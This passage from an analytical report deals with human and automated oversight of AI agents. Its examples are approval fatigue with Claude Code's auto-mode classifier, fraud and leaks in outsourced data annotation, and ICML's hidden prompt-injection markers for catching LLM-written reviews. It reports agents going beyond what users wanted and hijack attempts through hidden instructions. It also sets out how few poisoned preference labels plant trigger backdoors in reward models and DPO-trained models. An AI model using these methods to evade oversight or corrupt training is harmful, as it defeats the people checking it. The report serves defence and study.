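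The low initial catch rate matters at least as much as the later decline. Even early in a session, more than four in five testers let the command through, which fatigue is unlikely to explain.

### Why adding the person hardly helped

Many organisations would respond to these results by using both checks, and Anthropic reports enough to work out what the two together would have blocked. The classifier blocked 937 commands, including 800 that a person approved. People blocked 143, including 6 that the classifier allowed. Either subtraction gives 137 commands that both blocked, so the figures agree.

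| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, and missed 110. That catch rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the classifier's alone.

If the person and the classifier had failed independently, people would have blocked about 16 (13.6%) of the classifier's 116 misses. They blocked only 6, which suggests that the two tended to miss the same commands. This overlap reduced the gain from adding a person, but even 16 blocks would have brought the combined catch rate to only 90.5%. The person adds little mainly because people caught so few dangerous commands of any kind. It's unclear how general the overlap is, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used.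 If it showed the same few to many testers, the 116 misses may come from a handful of commands.

In general, if the first check has a catch rate of *c* and the second check catches a share *m* of what the first one missed, the two together catch

*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*.

Here *m* is 6 out of 116, or about 5%. The bank should choose a second check by its *m*, not its overall catch rate. Suppose the first check catches 80% of frauds. A second check that also catches 80% of frauds, but only a tenth of those the first one missed, raises the total to 82%. One that catches just 30% of frauds, but half of those the first one missed, raises it to 90%.

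Two human checks can also miss the same error. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. On one type of display, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, when random lapses would have produced 6.8%. *Errors in visual search* found that misses were almost entirely random when targets were easy to see, but that people tended to miss hard targets repeatedly. A second clerk would therefore be a good safeguard against fraud the first missed by looking away for a moment, but would probably also miss fraud that is hard to recognise.

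### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a decision to make that product the default. The testers were working on someone else's project in an artificial environment where a bad command couldn't harm them. A developer whose own files are at stake may check more carefully. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether a few people would catch most of these commands or the catches would be spread across many people. That difference would matter to a bank deciding whom to employ as a reviewer.

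The experiment also leaves out false rejections, which matter because a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100%. In an earlier post, Anthropic reported that an older version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, so the high catch rate probably doesn't come from blocking indiscriminately.

That post also reports a less favourable result for the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The person who made the request should be good at catching this kind of error if they are paying attention, so the hired testers' results may be a poor guide to how much a real user would add.

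Outsiders have also tested the classifier, though mostly on Anthropic's behalf. The safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks, which were deliberately harder than normal traffic, fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack recent Claude models running in auto mode, using malicious instructions hidden in what the agent read, and none succeeded. This is very weak evidence of how often the classifier misses attacks, because only 0.09% of such attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, which left the classifier almost nothing to catch.

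There is less research from outside Anthropic. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark called AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) included auto mode in a comparison but used another company's model as the classifier, so it doesn't test the version Anthropic's customers get. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation.

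The experiment is strong evidence that people clicking through prompts catch very little. It is weaker evidence of how much the classifier catches in normal use, and it doesn't show how well a careful reviewer with a short queue would do.

### How many people a queue needs

A short queue is expensive. If the bank's agent proposes *n* refunds an hour and a proper look takes *t* seconds, the bank needs

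*nt* / 3,600

reviewers. With 100 refunds an hour at 90 seconds each, that is 9,000 seconds of work, or 2.5 people who never pause. If each person reviews for 45 minutes in the hour and spends the rest on breaks or other work, the bank needs 3.3 people, which in practice means four.

With two reviewers working non-stop, the bank can handle 80 refunds an hour. The backlog then grows by 20 an hour, and 160 customers are waiting at the end of an eight-hour day. The reviewers can prevent this by cutting the time they spend on each refund from 90 seconds to 72. If one of them is off sick, the other has 36 seconds per refund. The standard of review can fall this way without anyone deciding to lower it, and the queue looks healthy until someone checks the decision times or the losses.

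When errors are rarer, reviewers spend more time for each one they catch. Reviewing 100 refunds at 90 seconds each takes 2.5 hours. If 1% of refunds are fraudulent and reviewers catch 80% of those, they spend about three hours per fraud caught, which is worthwhile if each fraud costs the bank $400. If only one refund in a thousand is fraudulent, each catch takes about 31 hours, and the bank would save money by approving everything. This is a reason not to spend the same amount of time on every refund.

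### Whether agents wear down the people who oversee them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way developers design agents damages the abilities that oversight needs, so hiring more reviewers or telling them to concentrate won't solve the problem. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging the agent's steps, and the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. Repeated approvals cause fatigue. Over time, people who let the agent do the work lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, since the better a system works, the less prepared its operator is for its failure.

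They add that training on human approval could be even more likely to reward answers that merely sound right when users are tired. The agent's reassuring summaries would then make the next user look even less closely.

The paper is a position paper with no new experiment, and its evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Anthropic's measurements are consistent with approval fatigue. The claim that people lose skill rests partly on self-reports and on early brain-activity research with people writing essays, a very different task from approving commands. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a potential one.

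They also discuss the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They think better explanations would help but wouldn't be enough, since a tired person won't read them carefully. They also respond to the suggestion that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary. They say nobody has shown this, and that training on human preferences can't fix the problem if the people giving those preferences are worn out.

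Some evidence suggests that people adapt, perhaps by overseeing agents differently. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from reading prompts to watching for trouble. In Passi (2026), *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, developers also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed it afterwards. A low catch rate at the permission prompt would be less alarming if these other checks worked, but neither study measured how many harmful actions the checks stop.

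### Shorter queues and different checks

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, and choosing among them is easier if we separate errors missed through fatigue from those missed because errors are rare. Rotation and enforced breaks reduce fatigue, but they do little about a reviewer who expects every request to be fine. In Anthropic's experiment, keeping everyone as alert as they were early in the session would have raised the catch rate to about 17%, so reviewers would still have let through about five in six dangerous commands.

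Sending reviewers fewer cases can shorten the queue and make errors less rare within it. Suppose an automatic filter clears 80% of the bank's good refunds and, by mistake, 10 of the 100 frauds. Of the original 10,000 refunds, 2,070 remain for the reviewers. Fraud now makes up 4.3% of the queue instead of 1%, and the same staff can spend about seven minutes on each case. But the reviewers never see the 10 frauds that the filter cleared. If they used to catch 60% of all frauds, they now have to catch more than two-thirds of the remaining 90 for the bank to catch more fraud than before.

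It matters who decides which prompts to drop, because users fed up with prompts tend to write very broad exceptions. Anthropic found that 43% of active users of the command-line version had created rules that in practice allowed almost any command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the trade-off between these "always allow" rules, which silently widen what the agent can do, and a sandbox, a closed-off environment that contains damage but has to be set up correctly. An agent can also ask the user to approve a whole plan or a batch of related changes. The user then has fewer decisions to make and more context for each, although the agent may still depart from an approved plan.

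Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility is probably the easiest improvement. The bank could let the agent issue refunds under $50 without review, up to a daily total, and send a person only those that are large or go to a new account. The daily total matters because a faulty agent could otherwise do a lot of damage through many small refunds. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo the action, which would help reviewers decide where to focus. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by November 2026, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

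For those cases, a second check should use information that the first one didn't have. A second clerk looking at the same screen would see the same e-mail and explanation from the agent, and would also expect nothing to be wrong. The bank could phone the customer, or have its software hold any refund to an account that didn't make the original payment. The software rule would miss many frauds, but a long queue wouldn't make it less reliable.

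## Outsourced annotation: junk work, shared accounts and leaked material

The bank can watch its own clerks, time their decisions and talk to them about mistakes, but it can't do this with the annotators whose work trained its assistant. The developer usually bought the labels from another company, which may have found the annotators through a third.

### How laboratories buy labels

An AI laboratory that wants 50,000 preference pairs will probably pay a vendor for them. The vendor recruits annotators, passes on the laboratory's instructions, checks the work and delivers the labels. Scale AI, one of the best-known vendors, hires independent contractors through two subsidiaries, Outlier and Remotasks, according to Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to 'Depraved' Content*. GlobalLogic, a vendor owned by the Japanese group Hitachi, rates AI answers for Google. According to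 AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, it employs some of its raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. (AWU-CWA is the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity is an advocacy group.)

The annotator takes a task from an online queue and submits the completed work, which another contractor often reviews before the vendor accepts it. The vendor may also mix in gold items, which are tasks with known answers, and the laboratory may check a sample of what it receives.

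Each company in the chain takes a share of the money. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports that raters whom GlobalLogic hired directly earned $28 to $32 an hour, while agency workers earned $18 to $22 for the same assignments. The Nation (2025) also puts agency workers' pay at around two-thirds of what direct hires earned. A laboratory that pays more for better labels can't be sure how much of the extra money will reach the annotators.

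Information also gets lost between the companies involved. Suppose the bank finds that its assistant misreads complaints about fees, and the developer suspects a few bad annotators. The vendor can look up which accounts labelled those messages, but it may have to ask a staffing firm who was using them, and if people share accounts, nobody may know who labelled a given message.

The chain also makes it less clear who is responsible for working conditions. In February 2025, a GlobalLogic task lead said the company had fired him after he circulated a survey about pay and conditions. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that these workers were Hitachi's employees and that Hitachi was responsible for their conditions, though Google does audit its suppliers against a code of conduct. That may be right under employment law, but time limits and training affect the labels as well as the workers,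 and Google sets some of the rules itself. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google used to encourage raters to skip specialist material they weren't qualified to judge, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

### Paying for speed

Suppose a vendor pays $1.25 for a task that takes five minutes to do properly, which comes to $15 an hour. An annotator who spends ten minutes checking the facts earns $7.50 an hour. One who pastes the task into a chatbot and finishes in a minute earns $75 an hour, or $60 if the vendor catches a fifth of the answers and refuses to pay for them.

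A time limit can restore this incentive even when workers are paid by the hour. A worker at the vendor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they were allowed five minutes to check a video for rule-breaking, even though it could last three hours. If the worker took ten minutes, the company paid for five, which would cut the $14 an hour that some Telus workers reported to $7. On some Outlier projects, according to a former worker, a task that ran past its maximum time expired and paid nothing.

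These accounts come from a survey of 160 American data workers and 15 interviews, which the two organisations carried out between April and July 2025. About 69% of respondents had to meet average times for their tasks, and more than half of those said the times were often too short to do the work accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally for this reason. Vendors can count skipped tasks, but a rushed label looks the same as a careful one.

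Only 14% of respondents said that the metrics they had to meet were completely clear. One GlobalLogic worker had to be 97% accurate while following documents that didn't cover many of the answers that came up. The report's headline figure on training is that 87% regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for, but this seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never", even people who got such tasks about once a month. A more useful figure is the 46% who said it happened at least several times a week.

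The percentages are a poor guide to annotators in general. The union and TechEquity campaign for better conditions, and they recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, where people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The survey also didn't measure label quality. Still, workers at several companies described the same problem with time limits, and the way their pay is calculated explains why it would lead to careless work.

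According to Eastern Eye, Scale AI answers complaints about conditions by saying that the work is flexible and contributors choose when and how they take part. Respondents to the survey did value flexible hours, especially those with disabilities or children. But two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at the computer with no tasks available, and only 30% said their employer paid for such time. Unpaid waiting gives workers a good reason to get through as many tasks as possible when they appear.

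### Junk work in "Bulba Experts"

Scale AI was supposed to staff "Bulba Experts", its programme to train Google's AI systems, with specialists in the relevant fields. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, recounts a June 2025 report on the programme by *Inc.* magazine, based on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a language model.

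A former queue manager, whose job was to review and approve contributors' work, said nobody checked whether the contributors had the degrees clients required. The team that assigned contributors once gave this manager's team 800 spammers, who spammed all of its tasks. The company didn't have enough people to track them all down, so many got paid, and some of those it removed came back by hiding their location.

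Scale AI told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything went to customers. Both accounts could be largely true. If a fifth of submissions are junk and reviewers catch 90% of it, about 2.4% of what the client receives is junk. If the volume of junk leaves reviewers less time for each item and they catch only 60%, that share rises to about 9%. The reporting is good evidence that a lot of junk entered the queue, but it doesn't show how much reached Google. Landymore speculates that it may explain some of the mistakes in Google's AI search summaries.

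The company's memos also called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This would have excluded honest workers there and missed anyone who seemed to be working from somewhere else.

### Who is behind the account

People sell and share annotation accounts so that workers can appear to be in countries with higher pay. Outlier pays different rates in different countries, so an account registered in the United States or western Europe is worth more than a Kenyan one, even if the same person does the same work on it. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters joined Facebook and WhatsApp groups under false names and found people selling accounts or offering to work on someone else's for a share of the pay. One Kenyan said he had recently worked on a Canadian's account and kept half the earnings. Another said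 Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

The size of this market is hard to tell because most claims about it come from sellers. Some sellers are frauds. One of the reporters paid $100 for an account and never received it.

A rented account makes the vendor's records wrong. They may show that a chemist in Canada rated the answers when the actual rater has passed no check and isn't bound by the chemist's promise of confidentiality. The labels may still be good, because the man with the Canadian account said that accounts were suspended for poor work, which gives renters a reason to be careful. If the labels are bad, the vendor can close the account, but the same person may already be using another.

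AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. The company didn't answer directly. It said that every contributor has to pass identity verification, that it looks for suspicious behaviour, and that it investigates and closes accounts where necessary.

### When a model does the annotator's work

Annotators began handing work to language models soon after chatbots became popular. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. The researchers used the workers' keystrokes and a program trained to recognise machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The experiment was small and chatbots were already good at summarising,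 so the estimate can't be applied to annotation in general. But the study showed early on that people paying for human-written text could be getting much of it from a machine.

Since then, models have become able to do the whole job, including the parts designed to catch cheats. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI agent that answers online surveys as an invented person. In 6,000 trials, it passed 99.8% of attention checks, which are questions meant to expose people who aren't reading, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer. The agent also imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. The study didn't measure how many survey-takers use such agents, and surveys differ from annotation projects. But vendors who rely on similar checks have the same problem, because a model reads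 every question.

A gold item has the same weakness if a current model can answer it. It will still catch an annotator who clicks at random, but not one who pastes every task into a chatbot. For that, the vendor needs items that careful people get right and models get wrong, and it has to replace them as models improve. Agreement between annotators who consult the same chatbot is also weaker evidence that their labels are correct, as it is with pre-filled labels.

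When annotators copy a model's labels, the laboratory doesn't get the independent human judgement it paid for and doesn't know that it didn't, even though the model's labels may well be better than a hurried person's. This does the most harm when the labels are used to test a model, because annotators who copy their answers from that model inflate its score, just as they do when they approve its pre-filled labels.

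One remedy is to let annotators use a model openly on some tasks, record when they do, and reserve other tasks for people working without one. Honest annotators would then have no reason to hide that use, but the vendor would still have to find out whether anyone was using a model on the reserved tasks.

### What the checks can detect

An identity check at sign-up shows that the account holder exists, but not who is working on the account a month later. Repeating the check at unpredictable times is better, because the vendor can compare the face at the computer with the one on the identity document. Neither check can detect an account holder who uses a chatbot to do the work.

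Typing records give more information about how someone produced the text. People who write an answer themselves usually pause, delete and rephrase, while pasted text appears all at once. But honest annotators may also draft in another program, or use dictation software because of a disability. In the union's survey, 34% of respondents reported having a disability. An agent like Westwood's can also imitate human typing. Timing records are most useful at the extremes. An annotator who rates a page-long answer in four seconds, for example, almost certainly didn't read it. A longer time doesn't prove that the annotator read the answer.

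Programs that judge from the text alone whether a machine wrote it carry a different risk, because they can flag answers that people wrote. Scale AI advised its supervisors to use ZeroGPT, one such program, during the Bulba Experts trouble. Suppose such a program catches 80% of machine-written answers and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 100 answers in 1,000 are machine-written, it will flag 80 of them along with 45 human-written ones, so more than a third of the flagged answers will be human-written.

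A hidden marker, something placed in the task that only a model would act on, avoids much of this uncertainty. The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, used markers in 2026 on the researchers who review its papers, and describe the operation in their post *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). One conference policy banned reviewers from using language models, and another allowed limited help from them. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either policy was fine.

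The organisers then hid text in the file of every submitted paper, instructing any model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. A person reading the paper wouldn't see this text. The organisers drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and copied out the result would often submit a review containing both phrases.

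They found 795 such reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model. For 51 of these people, such reviews made up more than half of those they wrote. The true rate of cheating was higher. The 1% is a share of all reviews, including those under the policy that allowed some help from a model. Most models followed the hidden instruction in over 80% of trials, but not all. The method was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so it probably caught mainly careless reviewers.

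The conference deleted the reviews and removed the 51 reviewers from its pool. Each paper had to supply a "reciprocal reviewer" to review other submissions, and 398 of these reviewers had broken the rule. The conference rejected the 497 papers that had supplied them. The other 108 people who broke the rule weren't reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so they lost much less for the same offence.

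False accusations matter when penalties are this severe. A person inspected every flagged review, partly to check that the reviewer hadn't simply mentioned finding the marker. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 0.0001. This is a far stricter standard than a low error rate for each review. A test that wrongly flags one honest review in a thousand would produce about ten false accusations in 10,000 honest reviews.

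However, the 0.0001 figure covers only coincidence, and reviewers may have other grounds for objecting to the penalty. The organisers' post describes no way to appeal. They did say that they were judging only whether a model had helped to write the reviews, not the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions.

Annotators often get less protection than this. In the union's survey, 31% of respondents said a vendor had suspended them, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. A former Outlier worker described losing three months of work for breaking unspecified "community guidelines". Support sent what looked like a template reply, and the suspension ended only after a manager the worker happened to know stepped in. A vendor that adopted hidden markers would need manual checks like ICML's and a way to appeal, because the people it accuses may be losing their income.

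Markers would also need some changes to work for annotation. A hidden phrase can turn up in an annotator's written explanation, but not when the annotator only picks the left or right answer. For those tasks, the vendor could hide an instruction to choose the plainly worse answer. It would have to leave these items out of the training data, and it would need several of them before accusing anyone, since honest people sometimes pick the worse answer too. If each marker works half the time, independently of the others, five will expose about 97% of annotators who paste everything into a model. More markers won't catch those who never give the model the hidden text.

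The method may stop working, because a marker looks much like the malicious instructions that attackers hide in web pages and e-mails, and developers are training models to ignore those. Almost none of the attempts to hijack Anthropic's recent models succeeded. Asking for two odd phrases is far more innocent than ordering a model to steal a password, so models may keep following markers for a while, but a vendor would have to retest its markers with each new generation of models.

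### Leaks from the vendor's own systems

Laboratories have to share instructions with many annotators, and the easiest way to do so can also make the instructions public. In June 2025, *Business Insider* reported that Scale AI had managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. According to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025), the reporters went through thousands of pages in 85 documents. They found at least seven confidential manuals for Google, which described problems with its Bard chatbot and how contractors should deal with them. They also found audio clips for training Meta's chatbots to speak and 700 prompts for an xAI project called "Xylophone".

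Other files listed contractors' private e-mail addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating", and some files named people the company had banned by mistake. Anyone who opened these files could see accusations that the workers may not have known about.

Anyone with the link could edit some of the documents, which put integrity at risk as well as confidentiality. A stranger could have changed the instructions, and hundreds of annotators would then have unknowingly followed the wrong rule. Ticong doesn't report that anyone did this. Scale AI said it was investigating and had stopped users from publicly sharing documents from its systems.

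The breach at Mercor in spring 2026 was more serious, and no annotator caused it. Mercor recruits professionals such as lawyers, doctors and engineers to produce training data for laboratories including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In late March, hackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that these versions were available for about 40 minutes and built to collect passwords and access keys from any system that ran them.

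Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands" of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack, and said it had moved quickly to contain the breach and brought in outside investigators. Meta confirmed it had paused its work with Mercor, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI said it was investigating but hadn't paused its projects.

Much of the other information about the breach comes from the hackers. A group called Lapsus$ said it had taken up to four terabytes of data and posted samples, which it said included internal messages and videos of contractors working with AI systems. The Next Web reports the four terabytes as Mercor's own finding, but Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* says the company had not confirmed the size of the leak or that the material was genuine. News reports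 also said the hackers might have obtained details of how laboratories select and label their training data. Mercor did not comment on those reports.

By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits. The plaintiffs say the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, data about contractors' faces and screenshots of their computers. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. If the plaintiffs are right, some of the most sensitive leaked material was information Mercor had collected to check and supervise its own annotators.

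### Limiting what one person can leak

A vendor can limit access by giving each annotator only the documents for their current project, opened through a named account that stops working when the project ends. This would have prevented most of the trouble with the Google Docs, but not the Mercor breach, in which the attackers sought credentials for the systems themselves. Holding less data would have been the best protection in that case.

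Vendors can also split the work so that no one sees much of it. Suppose the bank has 1,000 secret test questions, and each annotator has a 1% chance of leaking everything they see. If one annotator checks all the questions, there is a 1% chance that the whole test leaks. If 20 annotators check 50 questions each, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%, but each leak exposes only 50 questions. On average, ten questions leak in either case.

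For a secret test, splitting is clearly better, because the bank can replace 50 questions much more easily than 1,000. Leaks are also easier to trace, since the leaked questions show who had them. The benefit is smaller for customers' letters, because each exposed letter harms the customer who wrote it and splitting doesn't change the average number exposed.

Having several people label each item weakens this protection. If three annotators label each question, the average loss rises to about 30 questions. The bank has to decide whether catching more labelling errors is worth the extra exposure.

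Splitting up the information in a single case can also go too far. An annotator who sorts complaints doesn't need the customer's name or account number, so the bank can remove them. But an annotator who judges whether a payment is fraudulent may need the account history and will make more honest mistakes without it.

For the most sensitive work, a vendor can use a controlled workroom, where annotators work on the company's computers without their phones or access to the open internet. This makes it hard to photograph a screen, paste a task into a chatbot or lend an account to a friend, but it can't stop people from remembering what they saw. It also excludes many good annotators, including specialists who will only work a few hours a week from home. Some of the workers whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed took up online annotation because illness or childcare kept them from working elsewhere.

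Vendors also rely on non-disclosure agreements, which probably deter some leaks. But an annotator who is afraid of breaking one may not tell anyone outside the vendor that the instructions are bad or the time limits impossible, and the laboratory then hears about these problems only from the vendor, if at all.

### The cost of monitoring annotators

When people work at home, vendors often monitor their computers instead. On 27 October 2026, noyb, a European privacy group, filed five complaints against Scale AI over the Outlier platform, which it says has more than 900,000 freelancers. The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale* reports that noyb filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. The complaints rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which requires a company to have a legal basis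 for handling personal data and to collect no more than its purpose requires.

The complaints describe up to 19 trackers that record workers' keystrokes and mouse movements on the platform every few seconds, according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found it could turn the resulting file into a video of a whole work session. Workers also had to send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company, and then repeat the check without being told why. Four workers asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and according to the complaints, none received an answer.

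Scale AI rejected the complaints the next day as unfounded. According to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says it told workers about its practices and required their consent. It also says it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately, and that it doesn't sell workers' personal data.

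Repeated face checks, one of the practices noyb objects to, are intrusive, but they are also the most likely way to catch a rented account, which a single check at sign-up would miss. It is harder to see how quality control explains the trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook that Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français* lists among noyb's findings. Scale AI says it doesn't sell personal data, but that doesn't rule out passing some to these companies. Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* points out that sending them data doesn't prove that anyone used it for advertising. SocialMag's *IA : cinq plaintes en Europe visent la surveillance des travailleurs d'Outlier* adds that the findings come from the sessions noyb examined, not from an audit of every account.

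The regulators will also have to decide whether the workers' consent is valid. Under the GDPR, consent counts only if people are free to refuse, and an annotator who can't work without agreeing may not have much choice.

Outlier also has a screen-recording tool, separate from the trackers in the complaints. Centrum.cz reports that, under terms Outlier published in August 2026, the tool takes a screenshot about once a minute on some projects and sometimes records video. Scale AI says that contributors opt in and switch the tool on themselves. According to the terms, the images may include private messages and information about other people. At one a minute, an eight-hour day produces 480 screenshots per annotator, many of which would also show the client's confidential tasks. If a vendor keeps them, hackers have another archive to steal, much like the one that Mercor's contractors say they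 lost. The vendor could reduce the risk by deleting the images once it has paid for the work and keeping only a record of the time spent on each task.

A vendor can also give people less reason to cheat. Le Bonniec, a DiPLab researcher who interviewed Outlier workers, says the platform offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked for 12 of those hours would have 3.6 minutes per task. Basing the bonus on a careful check of a few tasks would remove one reason to rush without requiring the vendor to record keystrokes.

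## Deliberately false labels and how they are caught

Unlike an annotator who rushes for a bonus, a saboteur cares what the model learns. Suppose a gang pays one of the bank's payment annotators to label the gang's transfers as legitimate. This annotator has a valid account, works at a normal speed and gets most labels right. Typing records and repeated face checks would show nothing unusual.

### Who might do it, and what they can reach

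*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as someone who betrays an organisation's trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The paper is mainly about AI systems that might do this, but it draws on what security specialists know about people. (Martin is a former head of CPNI, the British government's protective security body.) Some insiders act on their own initiative, and others because an outsider manipulates, directs or coerces them. The most dangerous insiders are recruited and directed by a capable outsider, such as a hostile state.

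Few known malicious insiders joined with a plan to do harm, so a background check at sign-up would miss most of them. An annotator may work honestly for six months before someone offers money or makes a threat.

Martin and Mercer also say that the people who fine-tune models tend to be poorly paid gig workers whose ethical values are largely unknown. Low pay could make them cheaper to bribe, since $500 is about 33 hours' pay at $15 an hour. But low pay isn't evidence that annotators are less honest than better-paid staff, who can usually do more damage. An annotator who wants the model's answers to reflect their own politics might also mislabel data without being bribed.

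A dishonest annotator who compares answers can mark the worse one as better, and one who writes example answers can put false or biased content into them. An annotator who also writes the prompts can create a backdoor, which makes the trained model misbehave only when a particular word or phrase, called a trigger, appears.

The attackers in most of the research know far more than real annotators, who usually can't see other people's labels, the size of the dataset or the training method. Annotators also don't score the answers that the assistant writes during reinforcement learning.

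### How many false preferences change a model

Researchers study deliberately false labels by falsifying part of a public set of preference pairs and training a model on the result. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an annotator who writes harmful requests containing a secret word and then marks the more harmful answer as better. They used Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

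With 212 false pairs (0.5% of the data), the smaller reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from 73% to 43% when the secret word was present. Without the word, it stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

The finished assistant was much harder to corrupt. About 5% of the pairs had to be falsely labelled before the secret word unlocked harmful answers, which Rando and Tramèr call likely impractical. When they ran the reinforcement learning twice over the data, or limited the attack to one topic, 3% was enough. They suggest that the training method tolerates false labels well because it already has to handle honest annotators who often disagree.

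An annotator who compares 50 pairs a day would need just over four days to falsely label 212 pairs, and more than eight working weeks for about 2,100 pairs, or 5% of that dataset.

Developers can also train an assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). This removes the stage at which much of the corruption faded in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested poisoning under DPO on the same public data with three models of about 7 billion parameters, again with a trigger. They report that falsifying 0.5% of the pairs was enough for the attack to work, but only if the attacker chose the right ones. The table gives GPT-4's ratings of how harmful Llama 2's answers were, from 1 to 5, after five passes through the training data.

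| Share of pairs falsified | Pairs picked at random | Pairs picked for their influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |

Random falsification needed eight times as many pairs to reach the same rating. The attacker found the influential pairs using a model already trained on the complete, clean dataset, which an ordinary annotator wouldn't have. A substitute model might not help much, because Llama 2's most influential pairs hardly overlapped with those of the other two models. The number of passes also mattered. After two passes, the ratings at 0.5% were 2.09 for the chosen pairs and 1.99 for the random ones.

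Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to falsify far more data when they didn't use a trigger. Falsifying a chosen 25% of the pairs had about the same effect as falsifying a random 50%.

Less ambitious changes can succeed with fewer false labels and no trigger. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 5% of the labels used to train LLaMA-7B to make its answers longer, which could raise the bill for customers who pay by length. The model wrote more than one trained on the original labels on 73% of test prompts, compared with 57% when the researchers chose less carefully which labels to flip. The attacker could see the whole dataset, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is a worst case.

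The choice of which labels to flip also mattered in Shi, Xie and colleagues' *SAFER* (2026), which tested newer reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. On a safety test scored out of 100, the smaller model scored 92 before any labels were flipped. It scored 93 after the researchers randomly flipped 5% of roughly 102,000 labels, but 83 after they flipped a carefully chosen 0.5%. Its score for ordinary chat hardly changed. Shi and colleagues didn't train an assistant with these reward models, and doing so might have reduced some of the damage.

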